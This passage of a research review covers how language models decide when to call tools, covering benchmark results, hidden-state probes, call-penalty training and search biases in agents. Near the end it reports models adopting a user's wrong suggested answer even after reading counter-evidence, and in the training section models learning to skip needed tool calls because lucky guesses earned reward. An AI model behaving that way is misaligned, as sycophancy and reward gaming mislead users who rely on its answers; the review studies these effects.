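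A rule-based program and the two model judges each labelled every response, and the majority label was final. Their agreement was 0.69, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The program alone would have been too strict, because it could mark a faithful answer as a failure if the model had paraphrased the value. The two judges outvoted it in 8.4% of cases.

Nineteen models completed the benchmark with valid records. Of the tasks that required a tool, Llama 3.1 8B handled the fewest correctly, at 47%, and xAI's Grok-4.3 the most, at 86%. The leading scores are too close to rank with confidence. The table shows seven of the models. The first four columns of figures are percentages of the tasks that required a tool, and the last is a percentage of the controls.

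| Model | Correct | Skipped | Ignored | Invented | Needless calls on controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.3 | 11.8 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3 | 15.6 | 4.4 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 79.1 | 14.2 | 5.5 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 79.0 | 18.6 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65.3 | 28.5 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.6 | 24.2 | 11.2 | 2.0 | 77.7 |
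| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.3 | 20.6 | 30.4 | 1.6 | 98.4 |

Skip rates ranged from about 12% to 29% across the nineteen models. In eighteen of them, skips outnumbered ignored and invented results combined. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, which ignored results more often than it skipped calls. For most of these models, a developer who wanted more correct answers could have gained more by getting the model to call the tool than by getting it to use the tool's output.

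The rates of ignored results somewhat understate the problem, because a model cannot ignore the result of a call it never made. Llama 3.1 8B ignored the result in 30% of all tasks that required a tool, but in 38% of those in which it called one. The rates also varied by profession. Among the seventeen models other than the two Llamas, the median share of ignored results by the program's count was 12.2% in finance and 0.7% in cybersecurity. Soni suggests that remembered share prices and company valuations may compete with the tool's figures, but the planted values could also be easier to spot in some fields.

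The models differed much more in how often they made needless calls. Seventeen of them called a tool on fewer than 2% of controls, while Llama 3.1 70B did so on 78% and the smaller Llama 3.1 model on 98%. Size does not explain the difference, since Qwen2.5 72B is about as large as the bigger Llama and made no needless calls. It handled 98% of controls correctly, compared with 9% for the bigger Llama. The bigger Llama also skipped 24% of the calls it should have made, so its problem was not simply a tendency to call too much or too little.

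Soni left three further runs off the leaderboard. In two of them, glm-4-9b and mistral-7b produced no properly executed calls on the tasks that required one, yet some of their answers named a tool as the source and gave a plausible value. ToolFailBench counts these answers as skips, although their results are also invented. The software that extracts tool calls from mistral-7b's text may have missed some real ones, so a skip rate near 100% is a reason to check the test harness before attributing the skips to the model.

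### How the prompt and the tools on offer affect the result

Most models make few needless calls in ToolFailBench, but its prompts include rules that largely settle when to call a tool. Under the finance prompt, the model must call a tool for any specific value, such as a price or an exchange rate, and must not answer from memory. It must not call one for conceptual questions, which the prompt identifies by phrases such as "Explain X". The other professions' prompts follow the same structure. A good score on the controls therefore shows that a model can follow a clear rule, not that it can judge for itself whether it needs a tool. The rules also make the skip rates of 12% to 29% more worrying, because the models skipped calls they had been explicitly told to make.

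Models may call a suitable tool even for a task they can do alone. Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, gave 18 models 398 such tasks, including translating and summarising text. GPT-5.5 called no tool in about 33% of them, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning in about 14%. Yet GPT-5.5 passed 87% of the tasks and Claude 96%, so a test of accuracy alone would have missed the unnecessary calls.

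Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no needless calls in ToolFailBench. Besides the prompts, the most likely explanation for the contrast is how well the tools fit the tasks. A share-price lookup can't help explain an accounting concept, so a model can reject it without judging its own ability. Li and colleagues built their tasks from the tools themselves, so a model usually had a tool that seemed suitable. But models sometimes call tools that don't fit the task. According to *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026), when all the available tools were irrelevant, leading models correctly refrained in only 80.2% of cases on average, and error rates among open models reached 37.5%.

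The wording of the prompt can raise or lower a model's call rate. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models under five instructions, ranging from making tool use mandatory to forbidding it. With a neutral prompt, Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Telling models that tools were expensive reduced needless calls, but it also reduced calls on hard tasks that needed them. For Qwen3 4B, each call avoided on a hard task lowered accuracy about two and a half times as much as one avoided on an easy task. A measured call rate therefore applies only to the model and prompt tested, and a developer who rewrites the prompt has to measure it again.

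### Need, real tools and longer conversations

Whether a call was needless depends on what the model can do without the tool. One model may reliably do a multiplication that another gets wrong, so the same label can't be right for both. Li and colleagues nevertheless applied one set of labels to all 18 models, based on general criteria such as whether a tool supplies live data or heavy computation. They acknowledge that these labels will go out of date as models improve. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, instead ran each model ten times on every item without tools and counted the tool as needed if the model failed even once.

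ToolFailBench also fixes its labels in advance, but this does less harm. No model could know a planted value without calling the tool. On the controls, the seventeen models that rarely called gave correct answers without a tool at least 95% of the time, so they rarely needed one. The benchmark did not test the two Llamas on the controls without tools, so we don't know how many of those questions they could have answered alone. Their calls were probably pointless either way, since tools that look up prices or court cases do not explain concepts.

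A more serious drawback of mock tools is that they return a clean value that counts as correct by definition, so they cannot show whether a call would be worth making in practice. ToolFailBench treats every skipped call as a failure and every faithful report of the result as a success. Real search results can be irrelevant, as with "Sky Blue", and a model that trusted them as completely as the benchmark requires would sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one. The three-run test detects these errors because it uses a working search engine. A developer can get the benefits of both methods by running the real tool in all three conditions and logging requests and results to see where each failure occurred.

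Neither the three-run test nor ToolFailBench examines what happens later in a conversation. Yin (2026), in *Redundant Checks Before Action*, found that even an irrelevant earlier exchange can change whether a model calls a tool. In a simulated task, a model had to open a door. Its prompt listed which key worked, and an optional inspection tool could only repeat that information. With no earlier conversation, the model made the needless inspection in 14 of 48 sessions. When the session began with a user remarking that penguins are birds and the assistant replying "Understood", it made the inspection in none of 48. The door opened in every session, so the success rate did not reflect this difference.

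The order of the tools mattered too. In a version with a single door and two working keys, the model inspected first in 9 of 12 sessions when the inspection tool was listed first, and in 1 of 12 when the opening tool was. Yin tested only one model, served under the name deepseek-flash, with prompts in Chinese, so the size of these effects may not carry over to other systems. A developer can easily check for them by rerunning the free-choice condition with the tools in a different order and some ordinary conversation before the question, to see whether the model still calls the aid on the same items.

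## Why models misjudge when to call, and what improves the decision

A model might skip a tool call it needs either because its internal state contains no sign that it will fail alone, or because the sign is there but doesn't affect what the model writes. Cheng and colleagues tried to distinguish these explanations in four small open models. They gave each model a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search tool for the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common human falsehoods. They counted a model as needing the tool on an item if it failed at least once in ten unaided runs.

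Models either called a tool they didn't need or failed to call one they did need on 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of the factual questions. The call rates below are calculated from the counts that Cheng and colleagues published.

| Model and task | Called when it needed the tool | Called when it did not | Items where call and need disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 76% | 45% | 41.7% |
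| Qwen3-4B, arithmetic | 30% | 15% | 26.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 26% | 14% | 38.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, arithmetic | 25% | 31% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, factual | 32% | 18% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, factual | 40% | 34% | 41.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, factual | 43% | 21% | 30.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, factual | 26% | 17% | 32.8% |

Llama 3.2 3B used the calculator more often on problems it could solve without it than on problems it could not. In seven of the eight rows, never calling would have matched the model's need better than its actual decisions did, if skipping a needed call counts the same as making a needless one.

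The direction of the errors varied by model and task. On arithmetic, Qwen3-8B made needless calls on 38.2% of all problems and skipped needed ones on 3.5%. On the factual questions, it skipped needed calls more often than it made needless ones, 17.9% against 13.2%. Qwen3-4B showed the opposite pattern. A general instruction to call more, or less, would therefore help either model on one task and hurt it on the other.

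These rates depend on a strict definition of need. A model that answers an item correctly 95% of the time still has a 40% chance of failing at least once in ten runs. When Cheng and colleagues increased the runs from 5 to 15, the average share of arithmetic problems that needed the calculator rose from 26.2% to 34.7%. The definition also ignores utility, so some of the skipped calls might not have helped.

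### Reading need and action from hidden states

As a model reads a question, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. A hidden-state probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and turns the total into a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w the list of weights, b a constant, and σ a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Cheng and colleagues trained one set of probes to predict whether the model needed the tool and another to predict whether it would call it. They tested both on items left out of training and scored them on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

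The action probes scored above 0.4 across most layers and token positions. The need probes often scored that high on arithmetic, but in far fewer places on TruthfulQA. Long sums and large numbers make an arithmetic problem look hard, whereas a question that invites a popular misconception looks like any other. This matters for correcting bias because a base-rate problem is short and contains small numbers, so a probe that relies on visible difficulty could easily miss it.

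The weights of a probe also define a direction in the space of hidden states. Moving a hidden state along the need direction raises the estimated need for a call, and moving it along the action direction raises the estimated chance that a call will follow. If the two directions were the same, a stronger sign of need would always mean a stronger tendency to call. In the two Qwen models, they partly aligned in some middle layers on arithmetic, but were nearly perpendicular in the late layers at the last token of the question, where the model settles on its next word. The same was true in the much larger Llama 3.1 70B, where the cosine similarity was −0.018 on arithmetic and 0.026 on TruthfulQA (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular).

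Perpendicular directions are weak evidence by themselves. Llama 3.1 70B's hidden states have 8,192 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that large are almost always close to perpendicular. Two probes with perpendicular weights can also give correlated readings if the features they use tend to occur together.

Tracing individual items gives stronger evidence. Cheng and colleagues compared actual need, the need probe's reading and the model's action for Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. In most mismatches, the probe was right about need and the model did the opposite. Many of these probe readings were close to 0 or 1, so the mismatches were not just borderline items. Cheng and colleagues call this a "knowing-doing gap".

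They then made the models follow the probe, forcing a call when it predicted need and blocking one when it did not. On new items, mismatches on arithmetic fell from 41.6% to 9.4% for Qwen3-8B and from 37.8% to 14.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On TruthfulQA, they fell from 30.5% to 19.9% for Qwen and from 28.7% to 15.9% for Llama. Since the probe now made every decision, the remaining mismatches were its errors. They did not report whether the final answers improved.

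"Knowing" may still be too strong a word, because a probe can find information in a hidden state that the model never uses. Cheng and colleagues showed that the action direction has a causal effect. Pushing the hidden states along it reversed at least 94% of the wrong decisions on arithmetic and between 66% and 99% on TruthfulQA. They had no comparable test for the need direction, because no output of the model directly shows its internal estimate of need.

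### Whether models misjudge what they know

*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* offers a rival explanation, that models misperceive the limits of their own knowledge. In its experiments, models attempted each maths problem 1,024 times without tools, then were given a Python interpreter. If they judged their abilities well, they should have called it less on problems they usually solved alone, but there was no consistent relation between unaided accuracy and the number of calls. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on problems it got right more than 90% of the time unaided. On problems they got right less than 20% of the time, Qwen3-8B and Gemini 3 often made no call.

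The paper infers the misperception from the model's calls, but a model with an accurate internal estimate that didn't influence its calls would make the same ones.

Its test of the cause has a similar weakness. The researchers collected pairs of answers to the same problem, one with few calls and one with many, and trained models to prefer the first. Calls fell by 22.7% in Qwen3-8B and by 82.8% in ReTool-32B, a model already trained to use Python, while average accuracy rose by 1 and 3 points respectively. But training a model to prefer fewer calls should reduce them whether or not it changes how the model judges its own knowledge. The training may also have lowered accuracy on hard problems. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 43.3% to 33.3% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, though it rose from 26.7% to 33.3% on the 2025 AIME. Each has only 30 problems, so either change could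 be noise.

A model's misjudgment of its own knowledge also cannot fully explain the calls to irrelevant tools that the same paper recorded. A model that correctly judges it cannot answer alone may still wrongly expect the available tool to help.

Models' own statements about whether they need a tool give the rival explanation more support. Before each item, Cheng and colleagues asked their four models to answer yes or no to whether a tool was necessary. On arithmetic, the answers scored between 0.07 and 0.23, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On TruthfulQA, Llama 3.1 8B answered "no" every time. Asking the question also changed the models' decisions on 18% to 49% of the arithmetic problems, so the answers are weak evidence of what a model does when it isn't asked.

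The balance between the two explanations seems to vary by model. Wu and colleagues compared models' stated need for a tool with their actual need and their calls. GPT-OSS-120B judged its need well but did not call where a call would have helped, while GPT-5.5 misjudged its need in both directions. What Llama 3.2 3B said it needed had little to do with its calls. More generally, *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues that well-calibrated reports of uncertainty do not necessarily lead to consistent actions (*Incoherent beliefs & inconsistent actions in large language models*, 2025). Developers therefore cannot assume that a model will search when it correctly reports being unsure.

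### Prompts that discourage calls

Rewriting the prompt is the easiest remedy, but when Sun and colleagues tested prompts that discouraged tool use, these reduced necessary calls as well as unnecessary ones. Most models could do the easy tasks without tools, but almost none could do the hard ones. The table shows changes from a neutral prompt, averaged over six open models. Its last row shows a method that uses a hidden-state probe.

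| Method | Calls per easy task | Accuracy on easy tasks (points) | Calls per hard task | Accuracy on hard tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Only if necessary" | −0.09 | −0.3 | −0.04 | −1.9 |
| "Use sparingly" | −0.55 | −6.3 | −0.35 | −11.1 |
| "Use sparingly", after reasoning about need | −1.12 | −9.9 | −0.84 | −29.3 |
| Probe and opening sentence | −0.66 | −1.1 | −0.24 | −0.8 |

Asking models to call tools only if necessary changed almost nothing. Asking them to call tools sparingly lowered accuracy by 11 points on hard tasks, and having them first reason about whether they needed the tool made that loss worse.

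Part of that loss came from badly formed calls rather than bad judgment. Under the neutral prompt, the reasoning step reduced Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 79.5% to 31.2% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 83.1% to 47.9%. These models described a plan to call a tool but never wrote a valid request. Developers who add such a step should check the log for requests the harness could not run.

### Steering the decision with a probe

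The method in the table's last row trains a probe on 900 tasks, each labelled by whether the model failed it without a tool. If the probe predicts that the model can solve a task without a tool, the harness starts the model's reply with "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise, it starts the reply with a sentence saying a tool is needed. The model continues the reply after this opening sentence but does not have to follow it. Given one task that needed the tool and one that did not, the probes ranked the two correctly 89% to 96% of the time.

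On average, the method cut calls by 38% and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. On hard tasks, accuracy fell by less than a point, even though the method removed some calls there. Models often called more than once per task, so some of the removed calls may have been repeats.

The average includes a bad result for Llama 3.1 8B, whose accuracy fell from 79.5% to 69.7%. The opening sentence had little effect on Llama 3.3 70B, whose number of calls barely changed with the probe's threshold. Forcing the format of its reply controlled its calls, but its accuracy was only 56.0% at the middle threshold. Developers can also set the threshold too high. For Qwen3-14B, raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 cut total calls from 1,227 to 347 and accuracy from 92.4% to 66.0%.

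Sun and colleagues also ran the method on Qwen3-4B with the model's own judgment in place of the probe. They asked the model whether it could solve the task without tools and used the probability of "no" as the signal. At about 0.76 calls per task, accuracy was 87.1% with this signal and 90.4% with the probe.

Some of the probe's advantage may come from detecting questions that look hard. Sun and colleagues trained a second probe to distinguish easy tasks from hard ones, without using the model's own successes and failures. At one threshold, it reached 82.2% accuracy with 0.469 calls per task, compared with 84.8% and 0.456 for the original probe. Labels based on the model's own results helped, but difficulty labels provided most of the same benefit. The experiment doesn't rule out that both probes rely on surface cues.

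Wu and colleagues trained a small neural network, instead of a linear probe, on the last layer's hidden state. For most of their open models, the network predicted whether a search was needed more accurately than the model's own statements did. With the network deciding when to search, GPT-OSS-120B's score on the description task rose from 0.72 to 0.76. This matched the score from searching every time, though the model searched on only 72% of items. Mistral Small 3.1, which never searched when left to decide for itself, improved from 0.70 to 0.79.

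Estimating whether a model needs help can still lead to harmful tool calls. On word problems, where the calculator tended to make Mistral's answers worse, the estimator raised Mistral's call rate from 5% to 43%, and the model's score fell from 0.51 to 0.43. The estimator may well have been right that Mistral needed help, but the calculator was the wrong tool for these problems.

Wu and colleagues also trained estimators to predict utility instead of need, but these brought only small and inconsistent gains, even when the model had read a description of the tool. Need depends on the model and the question, both of which affect the hidden state before any call. Utility also depends on the tool's response, which does not exist yet, and on the model's skill in using it. A developer can partly avoid this problem by measuring average utility on each type of task in advance and using a need probe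 only where calls help.

Probes also require access to a model's hidden states, which commercial interfaces generally do not provide. Wu and colleagues built estimators for their six open models but not for GPT-5.5. Most of the other probing used models of 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters. Cheng and colleagues checked the probes' accuracy and directions on the 70-billion-parameter Llama but did not trace where that model's errors arose. Each model needs its own labels, and a probe may lose accuracy on new kinds of question. When Sun and colleagues applied a probe trained on their own tasks to six sets of search questions, it ranked pairs correctly only 67% to 80% of the time.

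### Training that charges for calls

Developers who can retrain a model may prefer to change the decision itself. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* shows why ordinary training can encourage needless calls. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a higher reward. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and each call costs c. One call is then worth making only if

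P(correct with the tool) − P(correct without it) > c

If the reward counts only correct answers, c is zero and even a tiny improvement justifies a call. A model could then judge its abilities perfectly and still learn to call a tool for almost everything. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B this way, its average number of calls on competition problems rose from 2.2 to 6.8.

Further training with a penalty of 0.05 per call on correct answers reduced the average number of calls across three maths tests from 5.1 to 1.7. Average accuracy fell by about one point. The paper does not count skipped calls separately. On the 30 competition problems from 2024, accuracy fell from 40.0% to 35.8%. This might be because the model skipped calls it needed, but 30 problems are too few to tell.

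*Translate-R1* (Jayarao, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) gives clearer evidence that penalizing tool calls can suppress needed ones. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B to decide when to use a translation tool for tasks in 22 languages. Before training, the model almost never used the tool, even for languages it understood poorly. The table shows results on multiple-choice questions, with tool use as a share of the two calls allowed per question.

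| Training | Correct, widely used languages | Tool use | Correct, low-resource languages | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 0.0% | 49.3% | 1.4% |
| No charge for calls | 82.3% | 77.2% | 76.0% | 66.2% |
| Fixed charge per call | 82.0% | 0.3% | 48.7% | 1.4% |
| Bonus for the fewest calls | 82.7% | 0.0% | 50.2% | 1.5% |
| Charge only after proven competence | 80.7% | 19.7% | 74.5% | 47.5% |

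Without a penalty for calling the translation tool, the model learned to use it when needed but also made many pointless calls. A fixed penalty removed those calls but did not stop the model from skipping useful ones. The model hardly used the tool in low-resource languages, where translation could have raised its score by more than 25 points. Jayarao and colleagues tried several penalty sizes, and all of them suppressed calls in this way.

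They trace the failure to lucky guesses. Training compares several attempts at the same question. If one attempt happens to be right without translating, a rule that favours correct answers that use fewer resources rewards it more than the correct answers that used the translation tool. The model then translates less, so it makes more lucky guesses, which training rewards in turn.

Their remedy penalises translation only if enough of the model's attempts without it are correct. A model that guesses at random eight times on a four-option question has a 90% chance of being right at least once, but only a 0.4% chance of being right six or more times. A rule that requires six correct answers would therefore almost never penalise this model for translating, but would usually penalise a model that understood the language. The conditions favoured the tool, because a 122-billion-parameter translator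 was helping a 4-billion-parameter model. A search engine that sometimes misleads the model would make it harder to learn when to call.

Penalising calls can also push a model towards making none. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-PO*, trained a 27-billion-parameter model with a conventional efficiency reward, and it drifted towards making no calls partway through training. Their alternative sets a call budget for each task before training. The penalty for an attempt is the number of calls divided by the budget, plus the share of the required evidence that the attempt failed to find, plus an extra penalty for repeated calls.

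For a task with a budget of four calls, a correct answer that finds all the evidence in two calls gets a penalty of 0.5. A correct guess with no calls gets a penalty of 1 because it finds none of the evidence. A full search that uses all four calls gets the same penalty, so guessing earns no bonus for efficiency. On GAIA, a test of long tasks with several tools, models trained under five of the six settings that Ye and colleagues tried made fewer calls and succeeded more often than the untrained model. On four other sets of questions, the 4-billion-parameter and 27-billion-parameter models kept or improved their success rates with fewer calls, but the 9-billion-parameter model lost accuracy.

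Rewarding calls can instead make models call too often. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) describes a bonus for correct answers that used an image-zooming tool. The bonus increased calls both on items the model failed without the tool and on items it could already solve, where a call could do harm. In *One Policy Is Enough* (2026), a chemistry model received a reward for making the required calls and no penalty for extra ones. It made 18.33 calls per question when 3.15 would have been enough, and in 97% of attempts it ran out of calls before answering. Adding a penalty for unnecessary calls fixed this.

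Training models to imitate good decisions, without penalizing tool calls, did not reliably reduce calls. Sun and colleagues trained models to answer directly when they could do a task alone and to call a tool when they could not. With 900 examples, accuracy rose by 2 to 3 points in three models, but only the smallest made substantially fewer calls. Training Qwen3-4B on 6,000 examples did not help.

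Penalising only unnecessary calls requires a standard for which calls are unnecessary. *LightSearcher* (2025) penalises extra searches only on questions that the model can answer from its own knowledge. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) instead has another model, GPT-5 Nano, judge whether "a competent model" could answer without the tool. That standard does not depend on what the model in training can do, so a weak model may lose reward for a call that it needs, even if a stronger model would not need it.

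## How bias enters the questions a model asks its tools

A model that calls a tool still has to ask the right question. Bias can enter a search in more places than a calculator's inputs, because the model writes the query, picks which results to open and interprets what it reads. An answer can therefore cite real documents and still reflect a one-sided search.

People's searches also tend to reflect what they already believe. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, had 768 people rate their beliefs about topics such as nuclear energy and then write a search term to learn more. The terms leaned towards the searcher's existing belief on all six topics, though only weakly (correlations of 0.13 to 0.24). In a similar study about food and drink, only 8% said they had worded the search to confirm their belief. People randomly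 assigned to google "Nuclear energy is good" ended up with more favourable views than those assigned "Nuclear energy is bad".

### Asking a question that could prove the model wrong

In a 1960 experiment, the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Someone who suspects the rule is "three even numbers" and proposes 8, 10, 12 gets a yes, but that set fits both rules, so the answer doesn't distinguish between them. Proposing 1, 2, 3 also gets a yes, which rules out "three even numbers". Confirmation bias, in this setting, is the habit of proposing only sets that fit the suspected rule.

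Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, turned this into a game for language models, with up to 45 rounds of guessing and testing. The feedback is always correct and needs no interpretation, so the game isolates how well a model chooses its questions. Models mostly proposed sets that fitted their current guess. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed 66 sets that contradicted its guess for every 100 that fitted, and it found the rule in 73% of games. Qwen3-32B with extended reasoning proposed 14 per 100 and found the rule in 41%. Models that proposed a higher share of contradicting sets generally found the rule more often. Testing sets that fit can expose a guess that is too broad, but the guesses in this game were generally narrower than the hidden rules.

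Two prompts borrowed from research on people helped some models. One asked the model for a set opposite to the previous one in some respect. The other asked it to track two rules, one for sets that fit and one for sets that don't. For the six models that reasoned at length, the average published success rate rose from 42% to 55% with the first prompt and to 57% with the second. For the five that answered without extended reasoning, the average rose from 19% to 25% with the first prompt but fell to 13% with the second.

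### Changing only the order of the results

Even with a good query, a search engine's ranked list may include documents that are wrong. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, followed ten models from query to answer. They generated 1,000 collections of documents about fictional people and events, which no model could know from training. Each collection has 19 to 29 documents, each typically 17 or 18 words long. One tool searches by keyword and returns up to three results, each with a title and a short snippet, and a second tool opens one document in full. They ran each model on the same collection under different conditions, keeping the question, the documents and the limit on calls the same.

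One collection is about who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. Three documents name Ines Ashdown, the right answer, two name Maren Morrow, and 15 are irrelevant. The first page of results always contains one document for each name and one irrelevant document, with either the Morrow or the Ashdown document first, depending on the condition. The snippets break off before the surname, and the model can make only three calls. In one run with Morrow first, Claude Haiku 4.5 searched once, opened the Morrow and Ashdown documents, reported that they conflicted and named neither person.

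Xiao and Yu treat sensitivity to the first result as a form of anchoring. Putting the wrong document first made models give the wrong answer more often. The increase ranged from 7.6 percentage points for GLM-5 to 66 for MiniMax M2.5. The effect was statistically detectable in nine of the ten models. The tenth, Claude Fable 5, returned too many empty responses for a reliable estimate.

Some of this is less irrational than it sounds, because a model that searches once and opens both documents has one source for each name and no tool calls left to find out that Ashdown has more support. Declining to choose is reasonable in that position, and GLM-5 did so in 89% of runs, which helps explain why its effect was small. A model that does choose may use the order of the results to break the tie.

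The logs show that the models went wrong at different steps. When the Morrow-type document came first, Claude Opus 5 gave the wrong answer in none of the 58 runs in which it opened the right document and in 43% of the 142 runs in which it didn't. Opening the right document helped MiniMax much less, since it still gave the wrong answer in 66% of the 181 runs in which it opened that document.

When Xiao and Yu instead put all five relevant documents in the prompt in full, they detected an order effect only in Qwen3-Next (7.5 points). Searching may make models more sensitive to order, but the two setups also differed in other ways. With the documents in the prompt, the models saw full text instead of snippets, used no calls to open documents, and could count three documents for one name and two for the other. A model with no detected order effect also didn't necessarily answer well, since GLM-5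 declined to choose in about two thirds of these runs.

The size of the effect also depended on the harness. Three versions differed in how they enforced the call limit and built the first page, and their estimates for Opus 5 were 7, 36 and 26 points. The estimates were positive for every model in every version, so the effect's direction is better established than its size.

### Continuing a failed search

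People often persist with a failing plan because they have already invested in it, which psychologists call the sunk cost effect. To look for a similar effect in models, Xiao and Yu wrote questions that take four documents to answer. One question is which organisation the curator of the Norwick Trials founded. The right trail leads to the curator, Dagny Hollman, and then to Cobalt Laboratories. Another trail leads from the organising committee to Ilsa Kalvane and then to Meridian Analytics, but does not reach the answer.

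Before the model began, the researchers put ten invented search steps along the wrong trail in its context and presented them as its own work. A neutral history had the same structure and nearly the same length but followed neither trail. They counted the model as changing strategy if at least one of its own searches returned mostly documents from the right trail.

With no history, every model in this comparison did this in every trial. Qwen3-Next did it in 87% of trials after the neutral history and in 23.5% after the dead-end history. In seven other models, the dead-end history lowered the rate by 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points compared with the neutral one, and MiniMax's rate did not change. The comparison excludes Fable 5 because its safety filter blocks invented tool histories.

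The length of the history can't explain Qwen3-Next's drop, and sunk cost may not either. Research on people ties sunk cost to personal responsibility for the failing plan, but Xiao and Yu detected no difference in any model when they described identical steps as the model's own rather than another assistant's. A simpler explanation is that the dead-end history supplied names to search for, and the prompt told the model to continue from where it had left off.

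An exploratory version rigged the results of the model's first five searches to favour the wrong trail, without inventing anything. Most Qwen3-Next runs ended before the rigging stopped, but of the 25 that continued past it, 24 found the right trail. Those 25 runs may not be typical, but they give developers some reason to worry more about an inherited transcript than about a few bad search results.

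### Suggesting a wrong answer

The third experiment tested confirmation bias by having the user suggest an answer. One question was who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables. In one condition, the user added, "I believe the answer is Maren Corvane, but I'm not sure", and asked the model to check. The right answer was Dagny Vantiel. Three documents supported each name, but those for Vantiel were first-hand records from the time, while those for Corvane were later attributions. The model could make up to eight tool calls.

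The table compares runs with a wrong suggestion to runs without one. Counter-evidence means a document that supports the right answer. The first three columns of figures show changes in percentage points, and the last shows the share of runs in which the model gave the suggested answer even after opening counter-evidence.

| Model | Accuracy | Retrieved counter-evidence | Opened counter-evidence | Gave the suggested answer anyway |
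|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −43.5 | −55.5 | −55.0 | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −42.0 | −41.0 | −42.5 | 0% |
| Qwen3-Next | −34.0 | −9.5 | −32.5 | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −21.5 | −0.5 | −7.0 | 45% |
| GLM-5 | −21.2 | 0.0 | −1.5 | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −15.2 | 0.0 | −1.0 | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +1.0 | 0.0 | +1.5 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +2.0 | +1.0 | +1.5 | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +2.0 | +2.0 | +0.5 | 0% |

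The changes for Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 are too small to distinguish from zero. Fable 5 again returned too many empty responses to include.

For the two GPT-5.6 models, the bias began with the search query. Sol put the suggested name in 68% of its queries, compared with 15% when no name was suggested, and the search tool returned documents containing that name. In the 66 runs where Sol opened counter-evidence, it never gave the suggested answer. The queries could reflect a preference for supporting evidence, or a habit of copying the user's words into a tool that matches words. Xiao and Yu's design can't distinguish between these explanations, and a search engine that matches meaning might produce a smaller effect.

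Counter-evidence appeared in Qwen3-Next's results in 66% of runs with a wrong suggestion, but the model opened it in only 25.5%. Haiku, GLM-5 and MiniMax usually opened it, but the suggestion still changed their conclusions. Among runs in which the model had read counter-evidence, the share ending in the wrong answer rose with the suggestion from 1% to 25% for GLM-5 and from 23% to 45% for MiniMax. MiniMax therefore often misjudged the documents even without a suggestion.

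Some of these losses may reflect sycophancy rather than confirmation bias. Correct suggestions raised accuracy by 2 to 30.5 points, so trusting the user helped when the user was right. When the models instead stated their own hypothesis before searching, only GLM-5's accuracy changed detectably, rising by 9.5 points. This result fits sycophancy better than attachment to a hypothesis, although the models' own guesses also differed in content from the users' suggestions.

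### Telling the model to look for counter-evidence

Xiao and Yu tested two instructions meant to reduce the bias on six of the models, in runs where the user always made a wrong suggestion. The first instruction was to search for evidence against the leading hypothesis before answering, and the second was to open at least one source for each candidate answer the model had seen. The table shows changes in percentage points from runs with the same suggestion and no added instruction.

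| Model | Search against the hypothesis: opened counter-evidence | Accuracy | Read both sides: opened counter-evidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +34.0 | +30.0 | +20.0 | +16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +39.5 | +40.0 | +21.0 | +21.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | +22.5 | +23.0 | +4.0 | +1.5 |
| GLM-5 | +1.5 | +30.1 | +0.5 | +11.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +7.0 | −10.5 | +4.0 | −12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |

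Telling models to search against their hypothesis worked better than telling them to read both sides in every model that improved. It almost completely corrected Sol, whose problem was failing to find counter-evidence. The instruction to read both sides did little for Qwen3-Next, perhaps because it covers only the candidates a model has already found.

With the instruction, MiniMax opened more counter-evidence but became less accurate. GLM-5 gained 30 points while opening hardly any more, so the instruction must have changed how it used what it read. GLM-5 had lost only 21 points to the wrong suggestion, so the instruction may help it more generally, but the researchers did not test the instruction without a suggestion. A developer who adds such an instruction should measure the accuracy of the final answers, because counting the opposing documents opened would have made MiniMax look better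 and GLM-5 look unchanged.

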